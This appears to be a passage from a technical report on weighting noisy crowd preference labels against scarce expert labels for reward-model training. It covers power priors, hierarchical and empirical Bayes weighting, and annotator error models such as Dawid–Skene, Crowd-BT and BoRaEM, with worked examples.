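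The rule can overstate how much information crowd labels carry, because it treats them as independent. Suppose 20 workers supply 100 labels each, and labels from the same worker have a correlation of 0.05. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 2,000 labels carry about as much information as 336 independent ones. A weight of 0.17 would then be reasonable even if the crowd were as reliable as the experts.

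A developer could also make the crowd count as 40 labels by choosing 40 at random and discarding the rest. But the share favouring the shorter answer would then vary between random choices with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, whereas discounting all 2,000 labels keeps the crowd's peak at 45%. Reznik finds that the best discount gives a lower total log-loss than the best subset. For a very large source, the advantage approaches half a unit per parameter. With one parameter, that is less than the 0.69 lost on a single 50–50 prediction, so the choice matters more for models with many parameters.

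Discounting can also make a posterior too cautious. *The Power Prior*, a 2015 review by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, shows that if two sources share the same parameters, a weight between 0 and 1 produces 95% intervals that contain the true value more than 95% of the time. The result is exact for linear regression and approximate for models such as logistic regression. It does not guarantee this coverage when the crowd's preferences differ from the target preference, which is the usual reason for discounting.

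### In what sense is a power prior optimal?

Raising a source's likelihood to a power is only one way to reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003) gave a mathematical justification for this method in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior*. They looked for the best compromise between a posterior that ignores the doubtful source and one that pools it fully.

They measured how far a candidate distribution g is from another distribution f by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

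KL(g, f) = ∫ g(θ) log[g(θ)/f(θ)] dθ

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when g gives substantial probability to values that f considers very unlikely. As Ye and colleagues describe the result, each candidate receives a loss of

(1 − a) × KL(g, ignore) + a × KL(g, pool)

The posterior from the power prior has the lowest loss of any distribution. Combining the logarithms in the two terms shows that, apart from a constant, the loss equals the divergence between g and a distribution proportional to ignore^(1−a) × pool^a, so it is smallest when g is that distribution. Both posteriors contain the expert likelihood and the initial prior, so each of these factors appears once with power 1 − a and once with power a, for a total power of 1. Only the pooled posterior contains the crowd's likelihood, so that factor has power a. The result is L(θ | experts)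 × L(θ | crowd)^a × π₀(θ), the same formula as before. According to the 2015 review, the result extends to several sources.

The best compromise depends on how one measures divergence. In the example, the pooled posterior is so narrow that any candidate with much probability far from 0.455 has a very large divergence from it, so a weight of only 0.1 brings the mean most of the way to the pooled answer. If the analyst reversed the order and measured KL(ignore, g) and KL(pool, g), the best compromise at that weight would be a mixture of 90% of the experts-only posterior and 10% of the pooled one. Its mean would be 0.667 instead of 0.492, and its two peaks would make the disagreement visible.

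*Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) criticises the reliance on KL divergence for a related reason, arguing that it makes the posterior sensitive to outliers, errors in the model and conflict between the prior and the data. The last is a particular concern here, because conflict between the crowd and the experts is often the reason a developer considers discounting.

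Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha's result also takes the weight as given. Each weight defines its own loss, which the corresponding power prior minimises. The posterior means of 0.690 at a = 0 and 0.455 at a = 1 are therefore both optimal in this sense, although they favour different answers. The loss also doesn't include the target preference, so a compromise can be optimal even if both original posteriors are far from that preference. As Reznik puts it, the result settled how to borrow but not how much. Choosing the amount requires evidence about how far the crowd's preferences differ from the target.

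## How should the weight of each source be set?

The right weight depends on how far the crowd's preferences are from the target. Developers never know this distance exactly, but if they did, a simple formula would give the weight. Most practical methods are different ways of working without the exact distance.

### The best weight for a known bias

Suppose n expert labels and m crowd labels concern the same type of comparison, such as a shorter answer against a longer one. As before, p is the probability that the target preference favours the shorter answer. The experts are unbiased, so on average a share p of their labels favours it. The crowd's average share is p + b, where b is the crowd's bias. Each label has variance s², which is at most 0.25 for a yes-or-no judgement and close to that when opinion is evenly split.

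At weight a, the crowd counts as a × m labels. Ignoring the two extra votes from a flat initial prior, the estimate of p is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × expert share + w × crowd share, where w = am / (n + am)

The expert share has an expected squared error of s²/n, all of it due to chance. The crowd share has an expected squared error of s²/m + b², because more labels reduce the first term but not the second. The experts' errors average to zero and are independent of the crowd's, so the expected squared error of the estimate is

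(1 − w)² × s²/n + w² × (s²/m + b²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w/(1 − w) = (s²/n) / (s²/m + b²). By the definition of w, the left-hand side is also am/n, so n cancels and the best weight is

a = 1 / (1 + m b²/s²)

The crowd labels then count as am = 1 / (1/m + b²/s²) labels. This can't exceed s²/b², however large m becomes. The table applies the formula to 40 expert labels and 2,000 crowd labels with s² = 0.25. The 40 expert labels alone have a typical error (the root of the expected squared error) of 7.9 percentage points.

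| Crowd bias b | Cap on the crowd's worth | Best weight for 2,000 labels | What the 2,000 are worth | Typical error, best weight | Typical error, full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 labels | 0.002 | 4 labels | 7.5 points | 24.5 points |
| 0.05 | 100 labels | 0.048 | 95 labels | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.02 | 625 labels | 0.24 | 476 labels | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |

The choice of weight matters most when the crowd's bias is large. With a bias of 2 points, full pooling is almost as good as the best weight, even though that weight is only 0.24. With a bias of 25 points, the crowd's labels are nearly useless, and buying two million more would not help.

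Reznik derived the same rule by finding the weight that best predicts new data under log-loss. The general formula is a = d / (2mD + d), where d is the number of parameters and D is the average KL divergence per crowd label between the crowd's preferences and the target. For a yes-or-no label with a small bias, D is about b²/(2s²), so the two formulas agree when there is one parameter. The cap becomes d/(2D). If a developer estimates a separate preference rate for each of fifty subjects, and the crowd is off by 5 percentage points in every one, the crowd can be worth up to 5,000 labels, or 100 per subject.

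The formula approximates the best weight well. In one of Reznik's exact calculations, 1,000 old observations had a success rate of 30% and the new data had a rate of 50%. The best weight was 0.0054, and the formula predicted 0.0060. Using the old data at full weight added 64 to the total log-loss over 4,096 new observations. The weight doesn't need to fall as new data arrive, because the new data reduce the old data's influence anyway.

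Reznik argues that a rough estimate of D is enough, since using twice the best weight adds only 0.15 to the total log-loss per parameter. But by the same formula, a weight ten times too low adds 0.70 per parameter and one ten times too high adds 3.35, so a developer who is unsure should lean towards the lower weight.

### From a known bias to a typical one

A developer who doesn't know the bias of a particular crowd may still have some idea of how much such groups usually differ. A hierarchical model uses this knowledge by assuming that each source has its own preference rate, and that these rates vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ. The difference between any two sources' rates then has variance 2τ².

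Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved that the two approaches can give identical answers. For normally distributed data and a flat prior on the common mean, the posteriors match when

a = 1 / (1 + 2τ² m/s²)

This is the formula for the best weight, with b² replaced by the expected squared difference, 2τ². They see it as an advantage that the weight falls as a source gets larger, because old data could otherwise dominate just by being plentiful. A similar match holds approximately for generalised linear models in large samples.

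The link lets people choose a weight by discussing how much crowds and experts typically differ. In the earlier example, 28 of 40 expert labels and 900 of 2,000 crowd labels favoured the shorter answer. If past projects suggest that crowds typically differ from experts by about 10 percentage points, the weight is 0.012, the 2,000 crowd labels count as 25, and the estimated preference for the shorter answer is 0.60.

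Adding more crowds helps only up to a limit. *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) derives the matching weights for several sources, which depend on one another as well as on each source's size. The formulas imply that K very large crowds are together worth at most K/(K + 1) × s²/τ² labels. With a typical difference of 5 points, one very large crowd is worth up to 100 labels, two are worth up to 133, and no number of them is worth more than 200. These limits assume that different crowds err in different directions, so that their average is closer to the target than any one of them. A bias shared by all the crowds breaks that assumption.

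### Learning the weight from the labels

Another approach is to treat the weight as one more unknown, give it a prior π(a), and let the labels update it. Ibrahim and Chen did this in their analysis of the AZT trials by multiplying the pieces together:

L(θ | earlier data)^a × π₀(θ) × π(a)

The average weights were oddly low. The lowest, 0.02, came from a prior with a mean of 0.50, and the highest, 0.53, required an extreme prior with a mean of 0.99. The formula lowers the weight even when the two trials agree completely, so these low weights are not strong evidence that the trials disagreed.

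The cause is a missing constant. For any given weight, the power prior has to total 1 over all values of θ, which requires dividing by

Z(a) = ∫ L(θ | earlier data)^a × π₀(θ) dθ

When the weight is fixed, Z(a) is a constant and the analyst can ignore it. When the weight is unknown, leaving out Z(a) multiplies the prior for each weight by Z(a), which can fall steeply as the weight rises. This is because the likelihood of a long series of labels is tiny, and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. For the 2,000 crowd labels, Z(0) is about 3.5 million times Z(0.01). Leaving out Z(a) would therefore nearly rule out a weight of 0.01 before the developer had looked at any expert labels.

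The size of the effect also depends arbitrarily on how the data are recorded. If an analyst records the same crowd data as a total, 900 out of 2,000, instead of as a list, the likelihood includes an extra factor for the number of possible orderings, and Z(0.01) becomes 26% of Z(0). Ye and colleagues object to the unnormalised version because two equivalent descriptions of the data should not lead to different conclusions. Chen and Lu (2026) give a severe example in *On the Computation of Normalized Power Priors*. In their simulated regression, Z(1) was about e^(−367.5), and the unnormalised weight concentrated near zero even though the analysis contained no new data that could conflict with the old.

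The normalised power prior puts the constant back:

prior(θ, a) = L(θ | crowd)^a × π₀(θ) × π(a) / Z(a)

Dividing by the normalising constant Z(a) cancels any arbitrary factor in the likelihood and leaves the prior for the weight as the developer set it until the expert labels arrive. Those labels then shift the posterior toward the weights at which the discounted crowd labels predicted them best. Z(a) is easy to calculate for a single preference rate and much harder for a large network. Because it is in the denominator, errors in it distort the posterior for the weight. Chen and Lu underestimated it at high weights, so their analysis borrowed too much from the discounted source.

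### What the learned weight does with unlimited data

Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that if two sources differ by any fixed amount, however small, the posterior for a learned weight collapses to zero as both sources grow in proportion. The posterior doesn't collapse to one even if the sources agree perfectly.

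Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) found in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that a Beta(p, q) prior on the weight becomes only Beta(p + ½, q), even with unlimited new data that agree perfectly with the historical data. Here p and q are the shape parameters of the beta distribution. A uniform prior can therefore become at most Beta(1.5, 1), which raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.6. In their example, two trials of the antibiotic fidaxomicin had nearly identical event rates, 71.5% and 70.9%, yet the posterior for the weight barely differed from the uniform prior.

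They explain that the weight describes variation between sources, and two sources provide only one difference to estimate it from. With more labels, that difference can be estimated more precisely, but there is still no way to tell whether it is typical.

Neither limit is as troubling as it first appears. The formula for the best weight requires a to go to zero, because a × m can settle at s²/b² as a vanishes. Pawel and colleagues' result for very precise new data implies that, under a large conflict and a uniform prior, the posterior for the weight peaks near the best weight but has a mean about three times as large. A weight that fails to reach one does waste information, but by Reznik's formula, holding it at 0.6 under perfect agreement adds only about 0.06 to total log-loss per parameter. The more serious problem is having too few expert labels to show how large the conflict is.

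### Forty expert labels and a uniform prior

The example of the shorter and longer answers has this difficulty. With a flat initial prior on the preference rate, the probability of the expert labels at weight a is proportional to

B(29 + 900a, 13 + 1100a) / B(1 + 900a, 1 + 1100a)

where B is the beta function. Gravestock and Held (2017), in *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes*, derive this expression for any number of sources. The chance of seeing exactly 28 expert votes for the shorter answer is 2.4% at a weight of 0. It peaks at 2.8% at a weight of 0.00125, then falls to 1.4% at 0.01, 0.18% at 0.1 and 0.09% at full weight. The expert labels therefore favour the best of these weights over full pooling by about 31 to 1.

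Yet if the developer starts with a uniform prior on the weight, the posterior mean is 0.33. On average the crowd counts as about 670 labels against the experts' 40, and the estimated preference for the shorter answer is 0.51. The posterior probability that the weight is above 0.08, the point at which the crowd's preferred answer overtakes the experts', is about two-thirds.

The expert labels raised the probability that the weight is below 0.01 from 1% to 14%. They could not raise it further because the prior put so little probability there. A uniform prior is not neutral, because with 2,000 crowd labels it puts 99% of the probability on the crowd being worth more than 20 labels.

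Under Chen and Ibrahim's link, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a typical difference of 1.1 percentage points between the two groups. A developer who uses the uniform prior has therefore in effect assumed an even chance that the typical difference is smaller than that, and only a 1% chance that it is above 11 points, though the observed gap is 25 points. The assumption also becomes more extreme as the number of crowd labels grows. With 200,000 crowd labels, the same prior gives even odds that the typical difference is below 0.11 points, which nobody would assume deliberately.

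More expert labels would fix the problem. If 280 of 400 expert labels favoured the shorter answer, the posterior mean of the weight would fall below 0.01 and the estimated preference would be 0.69. When a developer can't afford more expert labels, it makes more sense to put the prior on the typical difference between groups, because the plausible size of that difference doesn't depend on the number of crowd labels.

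### Other ways to choose

The same 40 and 2,000 labels lead to quite different answers under different methods:

| Method | Weight | Crowd counts as | Estimated preference for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-weight formula, taking the bias to be 0.25 | 0.002 | 4 labels | 0.67 |
| Hierarchical model, typical difference of 0.10 | 0.012 | 25 labels | 0.60 |
| Normalised power prior, uniform prior on the weight | 0.33 (mean) | 670 labels (mean) | 0.51 |
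| Empirical Bayes | 0.00125 | 2.5 labels | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out prediction of expert labels | 0.002 | 4 labels | 0.67 |
| Robust mixture, 10% on a vague prior | no single weight | varies | 0.63 |

The first row treats the observed gap of 25 points as the true bias. With 40 expert labels, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so the bias could plausibly be from 11 to 39 points. The crowd's labels would be worth 22 expert labels at the low end of that range and fewer than 2 at the high end.

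Ibrahim and Chen recommend a sensitivity analysis that tries several priors for the weight, ranging from little borrowing to a lot, instead of reporting results from only one. For a reward model, the most useful result is often the weight at which a decision changes. Here that weight is 0.08, which would be best if the crowd's bias were about 4 points. A developer can see that a 4-point bias fits poorly with a 25-point gap without settling on an exact weight. However, sensitivity analysis can't settle the decision when plausible weights fall on both sides of the weight at which the decision changes.

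**Optimised beta priors.** Shen, Carvalho and colleagues keep the normalised power prior but optimise the shape of π(a). The analyst sets the largest tolerable difference between sources. A numerical search then finds the beta prior that comes closest to giving a posterior weight near one if the sources agree and near zero if they differ by that amount. A second version minimises the average squared error over the same two scenarios. In simulations with 30 observations in each source, it reduced that error by 5% to 12% compared with a uniform prior. The two versions can give very different priors. For a tolerable difference of one standard deviation, the first gave Beta(1, 0.4), which favours heavy borrowing, and the second gave a prior concentrated near zero. The simulated sources were equal in size, which is an easier case than a crowd that outnumbers the experts fifty to one.

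**Empirical Bayes.** Gravestock and Held use the single weight that makes the new data most probable. Unlike a learned weight with a beta prior, this weight can reach 1 when the sources agree. In the example it is 0.00125, close to the result of the best-weight formula. But the method doesn't account for uncertainty in the weight, and with few expert labels its results can be badly overconfident. Under a normal approximation, it sets the weight to 1 whenever the observed gap between the sources is no larger than chance would typically produce. With 40 expert labels, this happens for any gap up to 8 points. If the crowd had a true bias of 8 points, the best weight would be about 0.02, but empirical Bayes would often choose 1.

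With a **robust mixture prior**, the developer sets a probability that the crowd can be trusted, instead of a degree of trust. Gravestock and Held describe a version for clinical trials that puts 90% of the prior on what earlier studies predict and 10% on a vague distribution. In a simplified version for this example, the developer puts 90% on the crowd's full-weight distribution and 10% on a flat one. The experts' 28 votes are about 27 times more probable under the flat distribution, so its share rises from 10% to 75%. If only 18 of the 40 experts had favoured the shorter answer, matching the crowd's 45%, the flat distribution's share would have fallen to 2%. The mixture can therefore move almost all the way to either extreme. Its weakness is that the result depends on the starting share. A developer who began with 1% on the flat distribution would have ended with an estimate of 0.50 instead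 of 0.63. The estimate is also an average, which hides the posterior's two separate peaks near 0.45 and 0.70.

**Held-out expert labels.** The most direct way to test a weight is to check whether it helps the model predict expert labels not used in fitting. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* compares several fixed weights partly by how probable each makes the observed data. Scoring the same labels used for fitting would favour the experts-only model in the example, so the scored labels must be separate. When labels are scarce, a developer can leave out one expert label at a time and predict it from the rest, as Chen and colleagues do with power priors on clinical data. For the 40 expert labels, the total log-loss from this procedure is 25.42 at a weight of 0, 25.38 at 0.002, 26.26 at 0.02, 28.16 at 0.1 and 29.36 at 1. Heavy borrowing clearly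 does worse, but the losses at 0 and 0.002 are too close to show whether slight borrowing is better than none.

Choosing the weight whose model best predicts held-out expert labels suits reward models because it requires no normalizing constant Z(a), no prior on the weight and no assumption that a single bias applies everywhere. It does require enough expert labels. If experts' true preference rate on one type of comparison is 70%, the developer needs about 200 held-out expert labels of that type to separate a model that predicts 67% from one that predicts 60% by two standard errors. The developer should hold out whole prompts, since labels on prompts the model has seen are an easier test. The chosen weight is the right one only if the experts are unbiased.

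No method is clearly best overall in comparisons from medicine. Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, simulated six cases, most of them using adult trials to supplement trials in children. A power prior with a fixed weight was competitive with methods that adapt to the data. Commensurate priors, which centre the new effect on the old one and estimate from the data how close the two are, gave the best balance. Procedures that first test for a difference and pool the data if they find none often did poorly, because tests on small samples often miss real differences. Empirical Bayes can fail with 40 labels for much the same reason.

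### Borrowing and false positives

An adaptive weight borrows when the sources agree and stops when they don't. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) explains why this can't bring a benefit without a drawback under the usual standard for clinical trials. That standard limits the type I error rate, which is the chance of declaring that a treatment works when it doesn't. The aim is to maximise power, the chance of detecting a treatment that does work, within that limit.

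They argue that, because the outside data are already fixed when the new trial starts, any rule that uses both sets of data, however elaborate, amounts to a list of new results that count as success. For many standard problems, statisticians know the most powerful such list for a given error rate, and finding it requires only the new data. A rule that borrows from the outside data can at best match that list's power at the same error rate.

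One of their examples is a trial of a drug in 40 children. The drug is of interest only if more than 20% respond. Without borrowing, the trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, which happens 4.3% of the time when the true rate is 20%. An earlier trial in adults had 12 responders out of 40. Suppose borrowing from it lowers the children's threshold to 12. If the drug works as well in children as it seemed to in adults, with a 30% response rate, power rises from 42% to 56%, but the type I error rate rises from 4.3% to about 9%. Adapting the weight doesn't avoid this. If the true rate in children is only 20% but 12 happen to respond, their results match the adults' exactly, so an adaptive rule borrows most heavily even though it should not.

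The result applies when a most powerful test exists and the error limit must hold however biased the outside data are. It doesn't rule out gains on average. Fauvel and colleagues found that borrowing reduced the squared error when the adult and child effects were consistent, and that the benefit faded as those effects diverged.

Whether crowd preference labels are worth using depends on the developer's goal. In training a reward model, the goal is mostly to reduce average error, so crowd labels are worth using wherever there is good reason to think their bias is small. In a release test, a developer may want at most a 5% chance of declaring that experts prefer a new model's medical answers when they don't. If that limit must hold however biased the crowd is, the crowd's existing labels can't make the test more powerful, and the developer has to collect more expert labels or accept a higher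 risk of a false positive.

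## How does discounting a source differ from modelling its errors?

Every method of setting a source weight leaves the crowd's answers unchanged and adjusts only how much they count. An analyst who knows how crowd workers make mistakes can instead use their answers to estimate what they would have chosen without errors. If workers click the wrong button a quarter of the time, a 70% vote for one response suggests that about 90% meant to choose it. Discounting and correcting look alike in code, since each adds one number to the loss, but they lead to different scores.

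### Three likelihoods for the same label

Let d be the score of the response a crowd worker chose minus the score of the other response. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the label adds log σ(d) to the log-likelihood. An analyst who doubts the worker can change that term in three ways:

| Form | Log-likelihood of one crowd label | Meaning of the extra number |
|---|---|---|
| Power | a × log σ(d) | a is the source weight |
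| Rationality | log σ(βd) | β is how sharply the worker tells better from worse (0 is guessing, 1 matches the target preference) |
| Flip | log[(1 − e)σ(d) + eσ(−d)] | e is the chance that the worker reports the opposite of the right judgement |

Suppose the target preference for one response is 90%, but only 70% of a large crowd choose it. In log-odds, these are score differences d of 2.20 and 0.85. Under the power form, the crowd likelihood peaks at 0.85 for any weight above zero. The rationality form fits βd to 0.85, so an analyst who knows that β is 0.39 recovers a difference of 2.20. The flip form with e = 0.25 recovers the target preference as (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 2 × 0.25), which is 90%.

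A correct error model also gets much more information from the same labels than discounting does. With a bias of 20 percentage points, any number of crowd labels is worth at most about six expert labels, even with the best source weight. If the analyst knew β exactly, 2,000 crowd labels would carry as much information about the score difference as roughly 690 expert labels. If the analyst knew e exactly, they would carry as much as about 210 expert labels. The analyst doesn't need to add a discount, because the predicted crowd share changes more slowly with d, so each label moves the estimate less.

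Modelling a source's errors gives the wrong correction if the assumed flip rate is wrong. If the true flip rate were 0.10, a 70% vote would reflect a target preference of 75%, but an analyst who assumed 0.25 would report 90%, and more crowd labels would make the analyst more confident in that wrong figure. With a flat initial prior, discounting can't overshoot like this because the fitted preference stays between the experts' figure and the crowd's.

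Correction also fails when most of the crowd prefers the wrong answer. In the earlier example of an accurate answer and a friendlier one, 90% of expert labels but only 40% of crowd labels favoured the accurate answer. Correcting with e = 0.25 changes the 40% to 30%, and correcting with β = 0.39 changes it to 26%, so both corrections move the crowd's figure further from the experts'. Both assume that errors weaken the target preference without reversing it. A flip rate of 0.625 would reconcile the two groups, but it would also invert the crowd's answers on every other comparison, including those the crowd judged well. The disagreement more likely comes from a bias that the workers share, which neither formula describes and a later section covers.

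The rationality and flip forms agree in the 90% example but differ on easy comparisons. When the target preference is 99.9%, the rationality form with β = 0.39 predicts that 93% of the crowd will choose the better response, while the flip form with e = 0.25 predicts 75%. The rationality form therefore suits a crowd whose workers struggle with close calls, and the flip form suits one whose workers sometimes click without reading. If a worker chooses a response that currently scores 5 points lower than the other, the loss gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.34 under the rationality form. It is only 0.01 under the flip form, because the label is almost certainly a slip under that model.

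An analyst can both discount a source and model its errors, as in a × log σ(βd). β moves the peak of the distribution, and a widens the distribution around that peak to allow for doubts about β.

### Why crowd labels can't fix their own scale

β is hard to determine because different combinations of β and score difference predict the same vote. A score difference of 2.20 with β = 0.39, 0.85 with β = 1, and 4.39 with β = 0.19 all predict a 70% vote. More comparisons don't help because, as Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiplying every score by a constant and dividing every β by the same constant leaves the likelihood unchanged. We can therefore learn from crowd labels that one worker is twice as discerning as another, but not how discerning either of them is.

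Shejole and colleagues set the scale of the scores by convention, so that their root-mean-square is 1. This is enough to rank responses, but not for a reward model whose scores have to match the target preference, because the size of the scores determines how much they count in training relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Expert labels can supply the missing scale if the analyst sets the experts' β to 1. If 36 of 40 experts choose the better response in the example, their log-odds are 2.20, and dividing the crowd's log-odds of 0.85 by this gives the crowd a β of 0.39. The analyst can then use this β to correct crowd preferences on prompts that no expert has seen, so a 60% preference becomes 74%. With only 40 expert labels, the estimate is imprecise. Moving the experts' log-odds one standard error either way gives a β between 0.31 and 0.51, and a corrected preference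 between 69% and 79%. The correction also assumes that the crowd's β is the same on both prompts.

The flip form has a similar problem for any single comparison. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) gives the example of a 60% vote, which could come from fully attentive people with a 60% preference or from mostly inattentive people with a unanimous preference.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

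Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each report given each true answer.

For preference labels, a confusion matrix can capture a habit that a single reliability score would miss. Suppose a worker who tends to favour the first response shown picks it 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. A vote for the first response multiplies the odds that it is better by about 2.4 (0.95/0.40), but a vote for the second multiplies the odds that it is better by 12 (0.60/0.05). A source weight would discount both votes equally, even though a vote for the second response is much stronger evidence.

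The estimates come from patterns of agreement. Take three workers who are each equally accurate whichever response is better, and suppose that the first agrees with the second on 74% of comparisons and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. If their errors are independent, then for any two workers

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. The three left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the first worker and dividing by the third gives 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so the first worker is right 90% of the time. The others are right 80% and 70% of the time. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the analyst has to assume that most workers do better than chance.

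With many workers and gaps in the data, analysts use expectation–maximisation (EM). They start with provisional answers, such as majority votes, and use them to estimate each worker's confusion matrix. They then use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeat. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". It gives workers' votes different weights. If the 90% worker chooses response A and the other two choose B, a majority vote picks B, but the weighted votes give A a 49% probability.

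The calculation relies on the strong assumption that workers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a tutorial by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), calls this the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Workers who all fall for the same misleading cue agree with one another more often, so the model mistakenly rates them as more accurate. The tutorial also shows that the number of unknowns grows with the number of workers times the square of the number of possible answers. With 227 workers choosing among "A", "B" and "tie", the model has 1,364 free parameters.

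In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) use patterns of agreement to weight people who train simulated robots. If errors are independent, the covariance between two people's votes is roughly the product of one factor for each person, as in the example of the three workers, and a standard matrix calculation recovers the factors. They simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The gain was largest where people differed most in accuracy. Every person had to label every comparison, which would be expensive for 200,000 pairs.

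An experiment by Chhan and colleagues shows how an error model can mistake different values for errors. Eleven simulated users wanted a robot to run forward, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, a weight of about zero separated the two groups. The method reverses votes with negative weights, so it could treat the minority's votes as errors even when they accurately reflected what those users wanted. Chhan and colleagues use the split to identify minority viewpoints and suggest learning a separate reward function for each group.

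### From Crowd-BT to BoRaEM

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every comparison has one true answer, so when the target preference is 60–40, it treats the 40% as mistakes. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) presents Crowd-BT, which avoids this by applying the flip form to Bradley–Terry probabilities. Crowd-BT also doesn't need several labels for the same pair, because it can check a worker's choice against scores learned from other pairs.

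Each worker in Crowd-BT has a parameter equal to 1 − e. At 1, the worker follows the Bradley–Terry model. At 0.5, the worker's labels have no effect on the scores. Near 0, the model treats each label as its opposite, so labels from someone who misread the instructions are still useful. Crowd-BT can start without expert-checked comparisons, contrary to an objection by Shejole and colleagues. Chen, Bennett and colleagues recommend starting every worker at 1 and using such comparisons only when bad workers may outnumber good ones. They also used the estimates to decide which worker should label which pair next, and reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the full labelling cost.

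Shejole and colleagues use the rationality form instead, with β running from −1 for a worker who inverts every judgement to 1 for an ideal one. Their method, BoRaEM, works as follows:

1. Start every item's score at 0 and every worker's β at 0.8.
2. For each comparison, multiply the current score difference by the worker's β to get x, and compute κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x). This is 0.25 when x is 0 and falls to 0.12 when x is 4. The step replaces the logistic curve with a quadratic one, which is much easier to maximise.
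3. Holding the scores fixed, set each worker's β to ½Σd / (Σκd² + 1), summing over that worker's comparisons. The 1 comes from a prior that pulls workers with few labels towards zero.
4. Holding every β fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the scores. Each comparison has a weight of β²κ, and a worker with a negative β pushes the scores the opposite way.
5. Centre and rescale the scores, adjust every β to match, and return to step 2 until the likelihood stops improving. (Steps 3 and 4 alternate several times in each round.)

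For example, suppose a worker with a current β of 0.8 has judged ten pairs, each with a score gap of 1. Step 3 gives a new β of 0.89 if the worker chose the higher-scoring item eight times, 0 if five times, and −0.89 if twice.

Each round raises the likelihood, but the procedure may converge to a solution that is not the best overall. Shejole and colleagues prove that every solution of steps 3 and 4 is close to the best available in that round. The theorem covers only scores between −0.1 and 0.1, where the strongest possible preference is 55%, so it offers little assurance about the much larger score differences in a typical reward model.

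They tested the methods on two sets of comparisons with known answers: which of two faces is older, and which of two passages is harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly. HBTL is an earlier method that also uses the rationality form but fits it by gradient descent.

| Method | Form | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | none | 79.01% | 68.04% |
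| Crowd-BT | flip | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | rationality | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | rationality | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On face ages, the best error model gains only 0.2 points. The set is large, with about 250,000 comparisons from 4,091 workers, and its creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with an obvious age gap, so few bad workers remained. The passages, which had about 19 comparisons per worker, leave more room for improvement, and Crowd-BT does best on them. BoRaEM and HBTL score almost the same on both sets because they share a likelihood, but BoRaEM is faster, taking 7 seconds on face ages compared with 83 for HBTL.

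The gains become large when the crowd contains many bad workers. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face-age data until they made up 44.4% of the workforce. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side and some inverted their answers. BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated badly. This is expected, because if 44.4% of workers invert their answers and everyone does the same amount of work, honest workers' labels outnumber the inverted ones by only 11% of the total.

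Estimating workers' reliability can reduce accuracy when the crowd is honest. In simulations with no adversarial workers and few comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the items more accurately than BoRaEM or Crowd-BT, because those methods had to estimate hundreds of extra parameters from the same labels. At the sparsest setting, 500 workers supplied four comparisons each. A project that relies on a few prolific workers, as Anthropic's did, can estimate each worker's reliability much better.

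### Correcting labels and then weighting them

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which corrects labels and then weights them. RGPO first fits a Dawid–Skene model with three answers (A, B or tie), keeps the most probable answer for each comparison and drops the ties. A labeller's reliability score is the average of the correct-answer entries in their confusion matrix.

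RGPO then gives each comparison a weight based on how far its labellers agreed, counting reliable labellers for more. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, leaving out ties, the consistency is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The comparison's loss is multiplied by ½(tanh(s) + 1). With five equally reliable labellers, a 5–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The discount is therefore mild, since even a near-tie counts for more than half as much as a unanimous verdict.

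Like a source weight, this multiplier doesn't move the peak of the likelihood. RGPO turns a 3–2 vote into a single label for the winner, so the loss keeps falling as the winner's reward margin grows, whatever the weight. If the model were trained on the five votes separately, the likelihood would peak at a 60% predicted probability that the winner is preferred.

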